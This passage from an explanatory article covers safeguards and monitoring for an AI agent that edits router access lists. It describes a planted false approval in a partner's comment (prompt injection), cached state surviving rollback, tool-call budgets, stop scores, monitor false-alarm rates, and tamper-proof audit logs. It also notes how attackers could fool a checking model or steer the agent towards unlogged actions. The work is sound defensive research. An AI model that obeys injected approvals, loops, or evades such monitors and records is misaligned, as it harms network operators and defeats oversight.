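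The agent may also need a rollback. Suppose it reads the comment containing the false approval and drafts line 15, and the gate rejects the draft. The operator's software then deletes the comment from the conversation and asks the agent to try again. But the model's server may still hold the results of processing that comment, cached to save time. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of seven families of open models in which these cached results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the deleted text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session's cached results after an aborted attempt.

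Some irreversible actions can be delayed. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which software queued an agent's external actions and checked them before release, which reduced irreversible mistakes. An email to a partner could stay in such a queue until the rollout had finished.

### Why a rollback rate says little

An operator might try to judge the safeguards by how often they reverse a change. Bilal and colleagues use a made-up example, not an experimental result, to show the problem. Software rolls out an access-list change 40 times on an emulated network. In 20 of the rollouts the change causes harm, and in the other 20 it is healthy. The safeguards reverse 18 of the harmful rollouts and two of the healthy ones:

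share of harmful rollouts reversed = 18 / 20 = 90%

share of healthy rollouts reversed = 2 / 20 = 10%

overall rollback rate = 20 / 40 = 50%

Safeguards that reversed ten harmful and ten healthy rollouts would have the same overall reversal rate of 50%, but they would be no better than tossing a coin. The rate can also rise because the safeguards have become better at spotting harm or because the agent has started proposing worse changes.

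Twenty rollouts of each kind would give only rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval is about 70% to 97% for a result of 18 out of 20, and about 3% to 30% for two out of 20.

The rates would look different on a live network, where most changes are probably healthy. If one change in 500 were harmful, these safeguards would reverse about 0.9 harmful changes and 50 healthy ones in every 500, so fewer than 2% of the rollbacks would be justified. On a network that changes once an hour, engineers would see two or three needless rollbacks a day and might start to override them.

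Bilal and colleagues also want test results to show how many rollbacks finished and how long they took, including the slowest. In their example, the network has 60 seconds to recover. A rollback that starts promptly but stops halfway could leave the network in a state that nobody has checked.

### Limits on the agent's own behaviour

Network measurements won't show that an agent has started to stray from its task. Zhang and colleagues argue for monitoring agents continuously, as security teams monitor computers for break-ins, and list endless loops and "tool-call storms" among the threats. An agent stuck in a loop could flood R1 with queries during an outage, when the router is least able to handle them.

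The simplest control is a budget. Bilal and colleagues set limits on the cost of tool calls, the amount of text the model processes and the time it takes:

Σ c(τᵢ) ≤ B_tool,  Σ ℓᵢ ≤ B_tok,  Σ Δtᵢ ≤ B_time

Here c(τᵢ) is the cost of tool call i, ℓᵢ is the number of tokens used in that step and Δtᵢ is the time the step took. For the EDGE-IN ticket, the operator might allow 12 read calls, one write and 20 minutes. The agent must also stop if required evidence is missing, a gate fails or its observations keep contradicting each other.

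A budget works only if every step counts towards it. Bilal and colleagues point out that a planner could keep producing an empty plan without making a tool call, so a limit on tool calls alone would never end the run. A cap on the number of turns would end it.

Stopping too readily is also a fault, so Bilal and colleagues propose subtracting one rate from another:

stop score = P(stop | too little evidence) − P(stop | enough evidence)

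In another made-up example, an agent stops in 42 of 50 cases that lack evidence and in 6 of 50 that have enough. Its score is 0.84 − 0.12 = 0.72. An agent that always stops or never stops would score zero.

Ordinary software can detect repeated calls by comparing each call with the last few, but it has to allow for legitimate repeats, such as checking every ten seconds whether routes have settled. It can also check whether each call falls within the scope of the ticket. An agent that is supposed to edit EDGE-IN on R1 has no obvious reason to fetch the configuration of a router in another city. Neither check would flag line 15, because it is a single edit to the right list on the right router.

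Few published monitors come with detection and false-alarm rates, and those for the language-model judge in *InfrastructureSentinel* were measured on an unknown number of cases. False alarms add up over a run, just as an agent's errors do. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls and its errors are independent, about 18% of 20-call runs will contain at least one false alarm. An operator could make false alarms much less disruptive by having the first alarm pause only the agent's write access, so that its read-only work continues.

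### Records that the agent can't edit

When a harmful change gets through, engineers need to find out how. Bilal and colleagues list the minimum that a record should contain. For an EDGE-IN ticket where the agent believed the false approval but the gate stopped line 15, it might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version of the policy in force | The edge access policy of 1 November |
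| Evidence the agent read, and its source | EDGE-IN as R1 returned it, and the partner's comment |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | "Fetch EDGE-IN from R1", and the reply |
| Drafted and executed patches | Lines 5 and 15 drafted, then line 5 drafted and executed |
| Checks that allowed the change | Approval CR-1042 and the three invariants |

Existing logs often lack the information needed to check whether an agent's actions happened in the right order. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed old agent runs through software that does this check. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the software could only flag risky types of action and couldn't check a rule such as "approval must come before the change".

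The software around the model should write the record, as with the gate's evidence. In Shah and Kathrotia's method, this software links the entries with hashes, as in He and Yu's signed telemetry, and stores them where the agent can't change them. A rollback of the agent must not roll back this store, because that would erase the evidence of the failed attempt. The method doesn't protect against an operator who can rewrite the store. An attacker might also flood the record with events or steer the agent towards an action that isn't logged.

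Shah and Kathrotia go further and audit what passes from one step to the next. For example, an audit could catch a summary that drops one of the user's constraints in three steps:

1. Before the agent reads the ticket, software copies the engineer's constraints to a separate list, so that text in the ticket can't alter them.
2. After each summary, a language model checks whether every constraint on the list is still there.
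3. If one is missing, ordinary software blocks the summary or puts the constraint back.

The second step needs a model because a summary may express a constraint in different words. An attacker could plant text to try to fool that model too. Ordinary software can do many other checks, such as comparing the names and addresses before and after a summary, or confirming that a helper agent has no more authority than the agent that called it.

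Labels can produce false alarms here as well. If a summary takes the trust level of its least reliable source, one outsider's comment makes the whole summary untrusted, including the part drawn from R1's own configuration. Summarising trusted and untrusted material separately avoids this.

Shah and Kathrotia tested a version of their system on 240 multi-step runs in which they had inserted faults. The records helped locate the original fault and revealed violations that did not show up in ordinary logs of tool calls. The checks that used no model took microseconds. Inserted faults are probably easier to trace than those in a real incident, where nobody knows in advance what went wrong.
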